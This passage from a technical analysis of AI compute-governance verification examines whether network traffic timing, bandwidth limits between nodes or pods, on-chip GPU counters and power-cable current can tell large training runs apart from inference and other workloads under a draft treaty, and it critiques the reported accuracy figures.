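The group size then equals the number of data-parallel copies, D. Since every accelerator has one place in the arrangement, the tensor and pipeline settings must satisfy

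T × P = N / D.

The system finds the order of the pipeline stages by comparing when their bursts occur, since the first stage's burst comes before the second's.

Liu and colleagues give the example of a job on 512 accelerators in 64 containers, where T, P and D are all 8. Correct clustering would produce 64 groups of eight accelerators. The group size divides 512 evenly, and each group's accelerators are in eight different hosts. Dividing 512 by the group size gives T × P = 64. If the timing shows eight successive stages, each layer must be split among eight accelerators, which matches the number in each host.

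Before this inference, the system uses the wiring to shorten each card's list of possible partners. Cards in the same position on different hosts connect to the same set of switches, called a rail, and the communication software keeps traffic between hosts on one rail. This cuts the list from 512 entries to 64. In the example, only nine of those are real partners, which fits the seven other cards in a data-parallel group plus the two neighboring pipeline stages.

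The constraints alone don't determine the group size. For this job, groups of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 cards would all divide 512 and could be formed without putting two cards from one host in the same group, so the choice of eight has to come from the traffic. The rule against grouping cards from the same host also fails for small models. If a copy of the model needs only four accelerators, one host can hold two copies, as in a single-node fine-tuning benchmark on *SAKURAONE*, the Japanese cluster. Matching cards in the two copies then belong in the same group, but the rule separates them.

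Finding the order of the stages may be harder than finding the groups. If a 30-second step sends 32 portions of a batch through eight stages, and the backward pass takes twice as long as the forward pass, each stage starts about a quarter of a second after the previous one. That delay is much less than the time covered by a single reading. Averaging over many steps could recover it, but Liu and colleagues don't report how often the system gets the order right.

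### The missing accuracy figure

Over six months of production use, SkeletonHunter detected network faults with 98.2 percent precision and 99.3 percent recall. The recall figure depends on customers reporting the faults that the system missed. Liu and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the inferred groups.

The fault results are weak, indirect evidence that the inferred skeleton is accurate. If the skeleton omitted many of a job's real connections, the system would not test them and would presumably miss more faults. But many pairs of cards share the same switches and cables, so a test between one pair can reveal a fault that affects another. A skeleton with too many connections would only add some extra tests. The inference could therefore be wrong fairly often without much effect on the fault figures.

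A proper test would compare the inferred groups with jobs whose settings are known, as Jiang and colleagues did for LLMPrism with five large jobs. Outsiders can't do this with the data Alibaba has released, because the sample on the SkeletonHunter project page contains the delays and losses of test messages but not the traffic readings. The page lists the code as still under internal review.

Liu and colleagues expect the method to fail for some customers, such as those who start a group of containers only to debug a model or who divide their models in new ways. They suggest checking whether an inferred skeleton keeps matching the observed bursts, and a verifier could run the same check.

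Ordinary training also may not always produce one burst per step. *HyGra* (2026), which describes a network simulator, reports that traffic between nodes settles at a steady level once a pipeline is full, and that steady and fluctuating phases alternate during training. In a 256-accelerator benchmark on *SAKURAONE*, pipeline transfers took 91 percent of one accelerator's time in communication routines, and the gradient sum took 4 percent. The traffic would still repeat at every step, but a verifier looking for long silences might miss the run. Mixture-of-experts models add variation within the step. Lei, Lee and colleagues note in *FAST* that these models' traffic shifts every few hundred milliseconds, too fast for one-second readings to capture.

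### Short-lived jobs

Alibaba's service has more than 40,000 accelerators and runs about 2,000 training jobs at a time, an average of about 20 accelerators per job. More than half of its containers last less than an hour. Liu and colleagues explain that customers often debug and test on cheaper containers before they start the real training. Containers in 512-container jobs last longer, with a median lifetime of 2.7 hours and an average of 14 hours. At busy times the service creates about 2,000 containers a minute, and a large job can take up to ten minutes to start all its containers, so traffic recorded very early would show only part of the job.

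An hour contains 120 steps of 30 seconds, which is enough for a frequency analysis. A verifier may not need to analyze a job that short, since even 2,048 H100s at 60 percent utilization would not reach the draft treaty's reporting threshold within an hour. But a customer can save the model and continue training in new containers, so the verifier would have to link successive jobs, for example by group size and step length.

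Small jobs are also common on other clusters. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) found that 95 percent of the jobs on one cluster requested a single accelerator. On *SAKURAONE*, jobs with at least 17 nodes made up 3.3 percent of all jobs but used 73 percent of the accelerator time, and about one in seven jobs with 17 to 32 nodes ran for more than a week. Few jobs would therefore be large and long enough to need a timing analysis.

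### Timing as evidence for a verifier

Traffic readings for each card reveal less about a prover's work than flow records do, so they may be easier to negotiate. In a network like Alibaba's, each card has its own connection to a switch, so a verifier could in principle take the readings at the switch without installing anything in the nodes.

Burst timing could also separate two customers' jobs on the same nodes, which LLMPrism would merge. The copies within one job can't drift apart because they wait for each other at every gradient sum, but the bursts of two separate jobs drift if their step times differ. With steps of 19 and 23 seconds, about two minutes of readings would be enough to separate the jobs. Jobs with nearly equal steps would take longer, and with steps of 30 and 30.03 seconds, the bursts would take about eight hours to drift apart by a full cycle.

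SkeletonHunter doesn't attempt this separation, because Alibaba Cloud already knows which containers belong to each job. A verifier who started with 40,000 unlabeled cards would have a much harder clustering problem and wouldn't know the N that the group size must divide. Independent jobs can also affect each other's timing. In the example from Cao and colleagues, competition for links slowed both jobs, and schedulers like *CASSINI* shift jobs so that one sends while another computes. Cards that keep a fixed rhythm together are therefore likely, but not certain, to share a job.

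The rhythm is also poor evidence of what kind of job is running. *Exploring Techniques for the Analysis of Spontaneous Asynchronicity in MPI-Parallel Applications* (2022) applies clustering to scientific programs that compute and communicate in a regular cycle at every time step. Tarraf and colleagues analyzed a molecular dynamics run that wrote its results to storage every 27 seconds on average, close to Alibaba's 30-second training step. A monitor on the back-end network would usually miss those writes. The exchanges between a simulation's nodes usually repeat much faster, and one-second readings would average them out, but the finer readings that a verifier needs for short training steps would show some of them.

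SkeletonHunter looks for equal groups of accelerators with no two from the same host, and these constraints could impose the structure of a training run on a simulation. For example, a grid simulation might be divided into 8 × 8 × 8 blocks, one per accelerator. Interior blocks exchange data with six neighbors, while blocks on the faces, edges and corners have five, four and three. Grouping the accelerators by similar traffic alone would therefore give groups of 216, 216, 72 and 8. A verifier could first cluster the accelerators without the constraints and treat very unequal groups as evidence against training. This check wouldn't work for simulations whose opposite faces connect, since every block then has six neighbors and similar traffic.

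## A two-node test of a traffic limit between training and inference

The simplest classifier adds up the bytes that pass between nodes and compares the total with a fixed limit, without considering the timing or pattern of the traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried this on real hardware in July 2026. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supervised the project through SPAR, a research mentoring program. Scher also co-wrote the draft treaty and the 2024 report on how to cap the bandwidth between groups of chips.

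A verifier can use a traffic limit as an alert or as a cap. An alert reports any job that exceeds the limit but doesn't restrict its traffic. A cap holds the network to the permitted rate, which makes a training run that depends on fast data exchange too slow to be worthwhile. Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose values for both from the same measurements.

### Two nodes and one link

The researchers rented two nodes from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Each node had two Nvidia A100 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece, and a single 100-gigabit Ethernet link joined the nodes. A small program on each node counted the bytes and packets going in and out and reported the totals every 15 seconds. They averaged these samples over five minutes. The bursts within a training step last milliseconds, so the training traffic appeared as a flat line, but a volume threshold can be applied without seeing the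 bursts.

For training, they fine-tuned a dense Llama 3.1 language model with 8 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts version of Mixtral with 3.7 billion. Both runs used fully sharded data parallelism, in which each accelerator processes its own data but stores only a slice of the weights. The accelerators fetch the missing slices from each other as needed, so both weights and gradients cross the network.

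The Llama model's weights take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. With four accelerators, each one stores a quarter of the weights and normally has to collect the other 12 gigabytes twice per step, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass. Summing the gradients and leaving each accelerator with its own slice of the result moves another 12 gigabytes per accelerator. In a ring, each accelerator therefore sends about 36 gigabytes per step, compared with 24 for plain data parallelism.

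For inference, they served a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which generated answers of up to 1,024 tokens. They also served Stable Diffusion XL to generate images from captions and Wan2.2 to generate five-second video clips.

| Workload | Traffic between nodes |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning either language model | 1–3 GB/s |
| Generating images, one request every two seconds | peaks near 700 KB/s |
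| Generating text | about 10 KB/s on average |

Video took so long to compute that its bursts were far apart, and it also stayed below 1 MB/s. Training sent at least 100,000 times as much as the text service and more than 1,000 times as much as the image service at its peaks.

### Choosing the limit

Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 1 MB/s, with a second alert if a node sends more than 2 GB in an hour. Their protocol for verifiers and provers instead gives a default of 1 to 10 megabits per second, or 0.125 to 1.25 MB/s. The proposed limit is near the top of that range.

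Where the limit falls within the range matters for the image service, because its peaks would be more than five times a limit of 1 megabit per second. Even under the higher limit, a service that sustained 700 KB/s for an hour would send 2.5 gigabytes and trigger the hourly alert.

The figure of 1 megabit per second matches a calculation by Scher and Thiergart for a pod of 128 H100s. They calculated that training Llama 3.1 405B, with a full set of gradients sent every 6.2 seconds, requires 131 GB/s in each direction. Serving the same model at 40,000 tokens per second requires only 85 KB/s, at 17 bits per token. They roughly estimated that published training methods that communicate less could together cut the training traffic to a ten-thousandth, or 13.1 MB/s. To slow even such a run about a hundredfold, they chose a cap of 125 KB/s, which is 1 megabit per second. The cap does not account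 for methods not yet invented.

Scher and Thiergart worried that such a cap might rule out generating images, audio or video. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that their tests ease this concern, but the image service passed only because their limit is eight times higher. The higher limit also protects less, since it would slow the hypothetical 13.1 MB/s run only thirteenfold.

Either cap would severely slow conventional training. One of the Llama runs sent more than 10 terabytes between the nodes, which would take about 83 minutes at 2 GB/s and nearly four months at 1 MB/s.

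Training methods with infrequent communication between nodes reduced the traffic about a hundredfold, but the run still triggered the alert. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that the limit withstands basic attempts at evasion, though further advances might defeat it. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn that such methods could make training harder to detect and shut down. A treaty that fixed the limit permanently would rely on training methods staying as they are.

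### Loading a model

The experiment produced one clear false alarm, when the transfer of model weights to a node's accelerators, which must happen before the node can serve the model, exceeded the limit. Llama 2 70B has 140 gigabytes of weights at two bytes each. Sending them over the 100-gigabit link takes at least 11 seconds and uses 70 times the hourly allowance. An operator would therefore trigger an alert whenever they loaded weights over the network to start a permitted service. Under a cap of 1 MB/s, the transfer would take about 39 hours. Scher and Thiergart calculated about 75 days for Llama 405B under their stricter cap and called the chips unusable without some exception.

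Sarbakysh and Moskvin regard this as a small problem and suggest several remedies. One is to average traffic over a longer period. A 140-gigabyte load averages 0.23 MB/s over a week, well under the limit. But violations would take longer to detect, and any other traffic of the same size would also stay under the limit.

Another remedy is to exempt bursts that happen rarely. Scher and Thiergart describe a physical switch that opens a fast connection periodically, for example every 48 hours. At 400 gigabits per second, the connection would need to stay open for only about 16 seconds to load Llama 405B. This would suit a company that serves one model for weeks, but it would be awkward on a rental platform like Alibaba Cloud's, where more than half of the containers last less than an hour.

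The weights could also go first to a server that the verifier trusts, which would confirm that they belong to a permitted model before passing them on. This would allow frequent loading, but the prover would have to send its most valuable files through that server.

The easiest way to handle an alert caused by loading is probably to check the direction of the traffic, since loading sends data one way and a gradient sum sends it both ways. The monitor already counts the two directions separately, and Scher and Thiergart suggest setting a separate limit for each. But reinforcement learning also sends new weights one way, so a rule that ignored all one-way transfers would miss these too.

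### From four accelerators to a data center

The text service produced little traffic largely because its model, Llama 2 70B, just fits on one node, using 140 of the node's 160 gigabytes of memory. The write-up calls the service "distributed inference" in one place, but its description of the method puts the model on a single node. With the model on one node, none of its internal computation had to cross the link, which carried little more than requests and answers.

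Inference with larger models can exceed the limit. Scher and Thiergart note that eight H100s can't hold Llama 405B in 16-bit precision. If two such nodes each hold half of the layers, each token requires sending 16,384 two-byte activations, or about 33 kilobytes, across the link. Scher and Thiergart cite speeds for 16 accelerators of about 5,000 tokens per second for reading prompts and 1,000 for writing answers. At those speeds, the link would carry 164 MB/s and 33 MB/s respectively. This ordinary, permitted service would exceed the limit by a factor of 33 or more. Its traffic would be between a sixth and a ninetieth of the training traffic in the experiment, a far smaller gap than a factor of 100,000. The gap can nearly close for models with many experts spread over many nodes, as in the DeepSeek-V3 estimates.

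The experiment also left out the transfers of cached context between machines that process prompts and machines that generate answers. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) describes this split as the industry standard and names DeepSeek and Google's Gemini among its users. Each cache transfer in the paper's test was about 256 megabytes. Under a 1 MB/s cap, one transfer would take more than four minutes, and eight in an hour would trigger the volume alert.

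Long prompts make the problem much worse. In an example from *Lynx* (2026), a single request produces 23.5 gigabytes of cache. That takes about two seconds to send over a 100-gigabit link like the one in the experiment, and six and a half hours at 1 MB/s.

AI agents, which work through a task over many turns, can send such a cache repeatedly. According to *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026), DeepSeek's system chooses a machine to write each answer based on how busy the machines are, and sends that machine the full cache at every turn. The cache for a 64,000-token context in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model takes up about 21 gigabytes, so ten turns near that length would move about 210 gigabytes, more than loading the model would.

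The experiment included no simulations. The earlier estimate for a grid simulation, 2.5 GB/s leaving a node, is within the range Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured for training. A limit of 1 MB/s would flag nearly every simulation that spans several nodes, except Monte Carlo programs and others that hardly communicate.

The limit would also flag training that the draft treaty allows. Four A100s running at their full rated speed for 83 minutes perform about 6 × 10^18 operations, less than a thousandth of the treaty's reporting threshold. The test shows that a traffic limit can detect training on two nodes, but the amount of traffic is a poor indicator of whether the run is large enough to matter. A verifier would do better to first clear small jobs, based on how many accelerators they use and for how many days, and then apply the limit to the rest.

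The experiment also can't be used to estimate an error rate, because the researchers chose the thresholds by looking at graphs of the same runs. They describe the values as specific to their models and cluster. With so few workloads and such a wide gap between training and inference, many other thresholds would have separated the two just as well.

The test also differed from a treaty in that the monitor was software running on the nodes it monitored. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that in this version a prover would control the whole measurement and could easily falsify it. They point to a concurrent prototype by Amodo, which limits bandwidth with separate network processors.

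### Drawing the boundary around a pod

Many of these false alarms arise because the boundary runs around a single node. If it runs around a pod, accelerators inside can exchange data freely, and the limit applies only to data that enters or leaves. Scher and Thiergart chose pods of 128 accelerators because Llama 405B was mostly trained with groups of that size for each copy of the model, and because larger groups also make inference more efficient. A pod that size could hold both halves of Llama 405B in the example above and keep the transfers of cached context inside.

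Keeping the caches inside sealed pods would probably leave some accelerators idle more often. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) explains that the number and type of requests change constantly, so either the machines that read prompts or those that write answers end up underused. An operator with one large network can pair any machine that reads prompts with any that writes answers, but each sealed pod would have to balance the two on its own.

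Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* gives a more detailed pod design. The company, which has a stake in the outcome, develops systems that produce cryptographic evidence of where and how an AI job ran, according to *Lucid Computing*, a profile by the research fellowship program MATS. The pod is one Nvidia rack with 72 accelerators, which can serve a model with 6 trillion parameters. The cap is 1 gigabit per second (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over a minute. That is 1,000 times the cap that Scher and Thiergart calculated, for a pod with little more than half as many accelerators.

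Lucid Computing gets the higher figure by assuming faster hardware and a wider range of requests. It estimates that the rack can read up to 450,000 tokens per second. At four bytes per token, this is 1.8 MB/s of text, or 5 to 6 MB/s with encryption and web protocol overhead. Prompts full of images could raise the traffic to between 30 and 60 MB/s, and the cap allows twice that.

Plain text alone would therefore exceed the 1 MB/s limit from the two-node test. The 1.4 MB/s that Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculated for a pod of 72 accelerators would also exceed it, and is above the top of their default range. A limit measured on two A100s can't simply carry over to a rack, so a treaty would probably have to set the limit per accelerator and revise it as chips get faster.

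The design adds a router that sends each request to a randomly chosen pod, to make it hard for pods to cooperate on one training run. Systems that keep the cache from earlier turns of a conversation need to process only the new tokens, as *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* describes. With random routing, the next message usually reaches a pod without that cache, and the pod has to process the whole conversation again. Web searches and code execution would also have to move outside the pods. Lucid Computing calls this the most burdensome requirement for developers and expects it to disrupt interactive debugging and research that needs custom software.

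Lucid Computing estimates that its restrictions would make a 60-trillion-parameter model at least 350 times as expensive to train. An AI model generated the analysis behind this estimate, and nobody had built the system or tested it against an adversary when the company published the design. The training run in the analysis takes about 10^27 operations, a thousand times the draft treaty's ceiling. The company makes no claim about training models that fit inside one pod, or about fine-tuning and reinforcement learning inside one.

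Those exclusions cover much of what the draft treaty would restrict. The table compares the three boundaries. Its last column gives the shortest time the accelerators inside each boundary would need to perform 10^24 operations, assuming 60 percent utilization and 8-bit arithmetic where the chip supports it. The rack's time is given as a range because it is unclear whether its rated speed includes the shortcut that training seldom uses.

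| Boundary | Limit in each direction | Time to load a model | Time to 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One node in the two-node test (2 A100s) | 1 MB/s | 39 hours for 140 GB | 85 years |
| Pod in Scher and Thiergart (128 H100s) | 125 KB/s | 75 days for 812 GB | 76 days |
| Pod in Lucid Computing (72 accelerators) | 125 MB/s | 13 hours for 6 TB | 27–54 days |

Either pod could break the ban in less than three months without sending any gradients across its boundary. A boundary around eight H100s would raise the time needed to more than three years, but it would also block the two-node service for Llama 405B. A verifier who wants to enforce a ceiling as low as 10^24 while permitting large services therefore needs evidence about what happens inside the pod. Training inside a pod is much less of a problem for a ceiling of 10^27, which one pod would need decades to reach.

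Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a planned test that may provide some independent evidence. The company plans to install a traffic limiter and other monitoring equipment on two servers, each with eight H100s, at a government-funded research institute that runs its own workloads. One goal is to detect traffic above an approved threshold. The institute will design the attacks without showing the company its plan, and the results will be published even if they are negative. Lucid Computing says the system is not treaty-grade and that nobody has solved how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 accelerators.

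## Classifiers that read the chip or its power supply

None of the network methods described so far has a measured false-alarm rate for telling training apart from everything else a data center may run. The fullest such figures come from two 2026 studies that measured the accelerator itself, one through counters on the chip and the other through its power cable. A treaty could reasonably set their error rates as the standard for a network-only classifier, so it matters how far the two kinds of classifier can be compared.

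### Nine counters, once a second

Nvidia accelerators report their condition through a software library called NVML. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari read nine NVML counters once a second. The counters give the percentage of time that the processor and the memory are busy, the amount of memory in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the data rates in each direction over PCIe, the connection between an accelerator and the rest of its server. Reading them does not slow the job or expose a model's weights or data. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff also wrote the draft treaty.

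The study covers 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data center accelerator. Of these, 867 were training, 352 inference and 185 neither. The training runs, 421 of which were disguised, included language models with up to 70 billion parameters.

For each 30-second window, the software calculates 166 statistics from the counters. Most are simple, such as averages, percentiles and measures of spread. Others are autocorrelations, which measure how closely a series resembles itself some seconds earlier. Power that rises and falls every ten seconds, for example, has a high autocorrelation at a lag of ten seconds. A random forest of 400 decision trees then classifies the window as training or not. In the version Rahman and Tajdari propose for real use, one forest separates AI from other work, and a second divides the AI work into training and inference.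 The second forest does not use absolute levels of power and memory, because these vary with the chip and the model.

The classifier detected 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of permitted work, with an overall accuracy of 98.2 percent. Its precision was 97.4 percent, but about 62 percent of the runs were training, a far higher share than a treaty monitor is likely to see. When Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on kinds of disguise it had not learned from, its average detection rate ranged from 43 to 100 percent.

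### Holding out runs, workloads and chips

These error rates come from five-fold cross-validation. The researchers divide the data into five folds, train the classifier on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until every fold has served as the test. The windows last 30 seconds and start every 15 seconds, so each one shares half of its readings with the next. If neighboring windows landed in different folds, the classifier could score well by recognizing readings it had already learned. Rahman and Tajdari prevented this by keeping all windows from one run in the same fold, which is called grouped cross-validation. The Berkeley researchers appear not to have done this with their message logs.

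Even with folds grouped by run, a run in the test fold usually had other runs of the same workload in the training data, because the study ran about 150 distinct workloads about nine times each. A treaty verifier will encounter programs that nobody has recorded, so the relevant test withholds every run of one workload, trains on the others, and repeats this for each workload. Accuracy in this test averaged 97.6 percent on undisguised workloads.

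The average is encouraging, but it could hide workloads that the classifier always gets wrong. With about 90 undisguised workloads, two of these would be enough to lower a perfect score to about 97.8 percent. If one of the two were an inference service, its operator would face a false alarm in every window.

Rahman and Tajdari also withheld one chip model at a time from training. Accuracy was 100 percent on eight of the nine chips. For the ninth, the B200, it was 99.4 percent according to the paper's text and 99.8 percent according to its table. Surprisingly, these scores are higher than the 98.2 percent on familiar hardware. One likely reason is that many of the test workloads had already run on the other eight chips. The result is good evidence that a classifier can recognize a known workload on a new chip, so a verifier would not have to start again with every product release. It is weaker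 evidence that a classifier can recognize a new workload on a new chip.

Classifiers trained on a single data center chip model scored above 90 percent on other data center models, but those trained on a single consumer card often scored below 50 percent on data center chips.

### Weak points in the 98 percent

The 3.06 percent false-alarm rate is an average over a particular set of 537 permitted runs, of which 65 were scientific computing. Those 65 were kernels, short routines that repeat one kind of calculation, such as Fourier transforms and n-body simulations. A full climate or molecular dynamics program combines several kinds of calculation with communication and file writing. Flagging one in ten of the scientific runs would have added only about 1.2 percentage points to the overall rate, so that rate is almost no guide to how often the classifier would flag real simulations. The other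 non-AI runs were mostly cryptocurrency mining, rendering, video processing and idle chips. Rahman and Tajdari also acknowledge that they did not test inference services with many simultaneous users, which are probably the most common permitted use of a large AI data center.

The 1,404 runs were also short, averaging less than three minutes each and taking about 65 hours in total, so loading and warming up probably fill a sizable part of the recordings. Some of the 166 statistics measure how memory use grows in the first 30 seconds. A verifier who starts watching a run in its second week would not have that information.

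Accuracy barely changed with the length of the window, and was still 98.15 percent at five seconds. Five readings are too few to show the rhythm of a step that lasts several seconds, so most of the useful information must come from the levels of the counters and their short-term changes, rather than the slow repetition used in network methods. But levels don't always separate training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari examined the arithmetic intensity (operations per byte fetched from memory) of 286 non-training configurations on an H100. About 35 percent fell within the range of training, including many in which a language model was reading prompts.

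The paper reports 100 percent accuracy on undisguised runs when the training data includes the same chip models, but it also reports a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent. These figures seem to conflict, because every disguised run in the study is a training run, so false alarms can come only from undisguised work. Both could be true if one figure counts whole runs and the other counts windows, but the paper does not explain the difference. The number of workloads is also uncertain, since one passage gives 162, the categories in another add up to 152, and the counts in a table add up to 149.

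Rahman and Tajdari write that the classifier learned to recognize the NVLink traffic of collective operations, and that this is why training on several accelerators was easy to detect. None of the nine counters measures NVLink. The classifier may have picked up indirect effects, such as power falling while accelerators wait for each other, but the study did not test traffic patterns on NVLink. It also did not test communication between nodes, because every run fitted on one node with at most eight accelerators.

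The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much energy as running the model on them. Rahman and Tajdari regard this as a constraint that no operator can escape, but a verifier who reads only power doesn't know how many tokens the chip processed. Training on a million tokens could use about as much energy as processing three million tokens of prompts.

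### The current in a power cable

A verifier can measure the electricity flowing into a chip instead of relying on the chip's own reports. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a Rogowski coil around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. The coil senses the magnetic field that a changing current produces. It cannot measure steady current, so the readings show how the power draw fluctuates but not its level.

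Each trace lasted five seconds and contained about 10 million readings per second. Ordinary work accounted for 930 traces. Each of 17 open-weight language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, contributed 10 traces of inference and 30 of training. The training traces were split equally among full fine-tuning, LoRA and gradient accumulation, in which the program processes several small batches before each update. The other 250 traces came from 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting, Fourier transforms, memory copying and an idle chip. As in the other study, the non-AI workloads were mostly kernels, not complete applications.

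Training stands out mainly because each step ends with an optimizer update, which inference lacks. The forward and backward passes involve dense arithmetic and keep the chip's processing units busy. In the update, the chip typically reads each weight and its gradient from memory, makes a small correction, and writes the new weight back. This takes little arithmetic per byte, so the chip mostly waits for memory. The current briefly fluctuates less, and more of the remaining fluctuation is at low frequencies.

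Gargiulo and Kulp express the depth of such a dip as

D = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the signal) / (median of the signal)

where the signal is the strength of the fluctuating current. If it usually measures 10 units and falls to 4 during an update, D is 0.6. A steady forward pass gives a value near zero. A chip that briefly goes idle also produces a dip, so their rule checks that low frequencies dominate it as well.

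The main classifier is again a two-stage random forest, with 30 statistics per trace. Gargiulo and Kulp grouped their folds by model, which is stricter than grouping by run, so they tested the classifier on each language model after training it only on others. Accuracy over the three classes was 97 percent, compared with 55 percent for always predicting "training". The macro F1 score, which averages the F1 scores of the three classes and so weights the small inference class as heavily as the large training class, was 0.955.

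A verifier would also want a full confusion table, showing how many traces from each class received each label. Gargiulo and Kulp give only totals for the main test, but these are enough to bound the false-alarm rate. An accuracy of 96.6 percent on 930 traces means about 32 errors. If every error were a permitted trace labeled as training, the false-alarm rate would be 32 out of 420 permitted traces, or about 7.5 percent. If the errors were all missed training runs or confusions between inference and non-AI work, the rate would be zero.

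| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Nine on-chip counters | Current in the power cable |
| Readings per second | 1 | About 10 million |
| Length of recording | 30 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Hardware | Nine chip models | One H200 |
| Kept together in the folds | Runs | Language models |
| Accuracy | 98.2% (two classes) | 97% (three classes) |
| Macro F1 | 0.982 | 0.955 |
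| False-alarm rate | 3.06% | Between 0 and about 7.5% |

Gargiulo and Kulp set the dip rule's threshold so that it flagged no additional permitted traces in their data. Testing the rule on those same traces therefore understates the false alarms it adds. When they set the threshold on part of the data and tested it on the rest, the rule added 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points to the false-alarm rate. For kinds of disguise absent from the classifier's training data, detection ranged from 48 to 100 percent without the dip rule and from 98 to 100 percent with it.

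The extreme sampling rate was unnecessary. Almost all the signal's power lay below 20 kilohertz, and accuracy was still about 95 percent at 38,000 readings per second. At two bytes per reading, a thousand chips would produce about 76 megabytes per second at the lower rate and 20 gigabytes per second at the higher one.

Two features of the setup limit how well the result applies to large runs. Every training trace contained at least one complete update, but in Meta's run with 19-second steps, only about a quarter of five-second traces would, so a verifier would have to record for longer. The inference traces included only prompt reading, at the same batch size as training, and no answer generation. This made the test harder in one respect, because prompt reading resembles training more closely than generation does, but it left out much of a chatbot's work.

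### A second look at prompt reading

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), an independent check using the same chip model and type of probe, showed that the results depend heavily on how prompts are treated. Kimpson first refitted the classifier on the original traces, at 200,000 readings per second and with 25 statistics, and got 90.8 percent accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.891. The lower sampling rate is unlikely to explain the whole drop in accuracy, because Gargiulo and Kulp still reached 95 percent at 153,000 readings per second.

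Kimpson then applied two versions of the refitted classifier to his own recordings of a small language model. The table shows the share of five-second windows that each version labeled as training.

| Workload | Learned from ordinary work only | Also learned from disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 100% |
| Generating answers | 0% | 0% |
| Reading prompts | 2.4% | 100% |

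Retraining the classifier to catch disguised training made it flag every window of prompt reading, which is a permitted use. The test included only one prompt-reading run, and the model had 168 million parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to large services. The overall false-alarm rate hides this failure. It was only 16.7 percent of inference windows, because the recordings contained five times as much answer generation as prompt reading. Where separate machines read prompts, as at DeepSeek, the classifier could flag those machines constantly.

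Frequent alarms are another difficulty for continuous monitoring. Kimpson trained a classifier on the chip under observation, using examples of its permitted work, and raised an alarm when the classifier flagged three of five consecutive windows. This produced no alarms in more than eight hours of idling or in 57 minutes of non-AI work, but three in 28 minutes of generating answers, or about six an hour. Because the observation was short, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 16 an hour. An inspector could hardly investigate even six alarms an hour for each accelerator.

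Kimpson got better results by changing the task. His main method learns only what the declared work looks like and flags anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of training windows, disguised or not, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, most of it idling. An alarm means only that the work is undeclared, so an undeclared simulation also triggers one. The verifier must record every permitted workload in advance, on several days. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the method flagged all of it. When he used recordings from a single session, it flagged 29 percent of answer-generation windows from other days.

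### One meter for many chips

The coil fits around a cable because this version of the H200 is a plug-in card with its own power lead. In most large AI systems, accelerators draw power through connectors on a shared board, and a verifier could more easily install a meter on a rack or on the building's supply. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied this case with simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. They expect such meters to take about ten readings per second, a millionth of the coil's rate.

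At this scale the verifier looks for a power pattern that repeats with each training step, since total power falls whenever the accelerators pause to exchange gradients. The step length drifts as hardware heats up or slows down, which broadens the peak in an ordinary frequency analysis. Kimpson and colleagues instead apply a short-time Fourier transform to 16-second windows and look for the strongest signal whose frequency changes only slowly from one window to the next. In five-minute simulated records, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, if the meter took at least two readings per second and averaged over no more than half a second. When the simulated operator disguised its training, the method still detected at least 87 percent of runs within a day.

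The permitted work in this simulation was inference, so the 1 percent false-alarm rate doesn't apply to a data center that also runs climate models. Kimpson and colleagues also chose the size of the inference power fluctuations without measured traces to check them against. They warn that other loads with a regular cycle would trigger the detector, possibly including prompt-reading servers under steady demand. The search covers only steps of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. Meta's 19-second steps and Alibaba's 30-second steps are too long, although the detector might still pick up shorter cycles within them.

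### Adding chip readings to traffic records

The largest gap in network telemetry is training inside a single NVLink rack, which leaves no flow records on the back-end network. Chip and power readings can fill this gap because the chips still draw power and fill their memory.

The readings would also help a verifier estimate the size of a run, because power draw roughly tracks utilization, which flow records don't show. NVML's "GPU utilization" counter is less helpful than its name suggests, because it measures the share of time the chip is running anything, however inefficiently.

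Memory use can also help distinguish training from inference. In a common setup, full training needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimizer state, while inference needs two bytes per parameter for the weights. A model with 8 billion parameters would therefore need about 128 gigabytes for training and 16 for inference. The gap is smaller in practice because inference services fill spare memory with cached context, and large training runs split the optimizer state across many chips.

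Neither study can show which chips work together. In ten days, 1,024 H100s could complete either one run above the treaty's ceiling or 128 separate jobs too small to need approval. A classifier that examines each chip separately would label every chip "training" in both cases, so the verifier would need the communication graph to tell the cases apart.

Flow records could show which accelerators belong to the same job, and the chip classifier's results could then be combined by vote within each job. Voting would cancel random errors, so a 3 percent false-alarm rate per window could fall to a very low rate for a whole job. It would not correct the kind of error that Kimpson found, in which the classifier is wrong about one type of work every time, so a hundred machines processing prompts would all raise false alarms.

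### Trusting the readings

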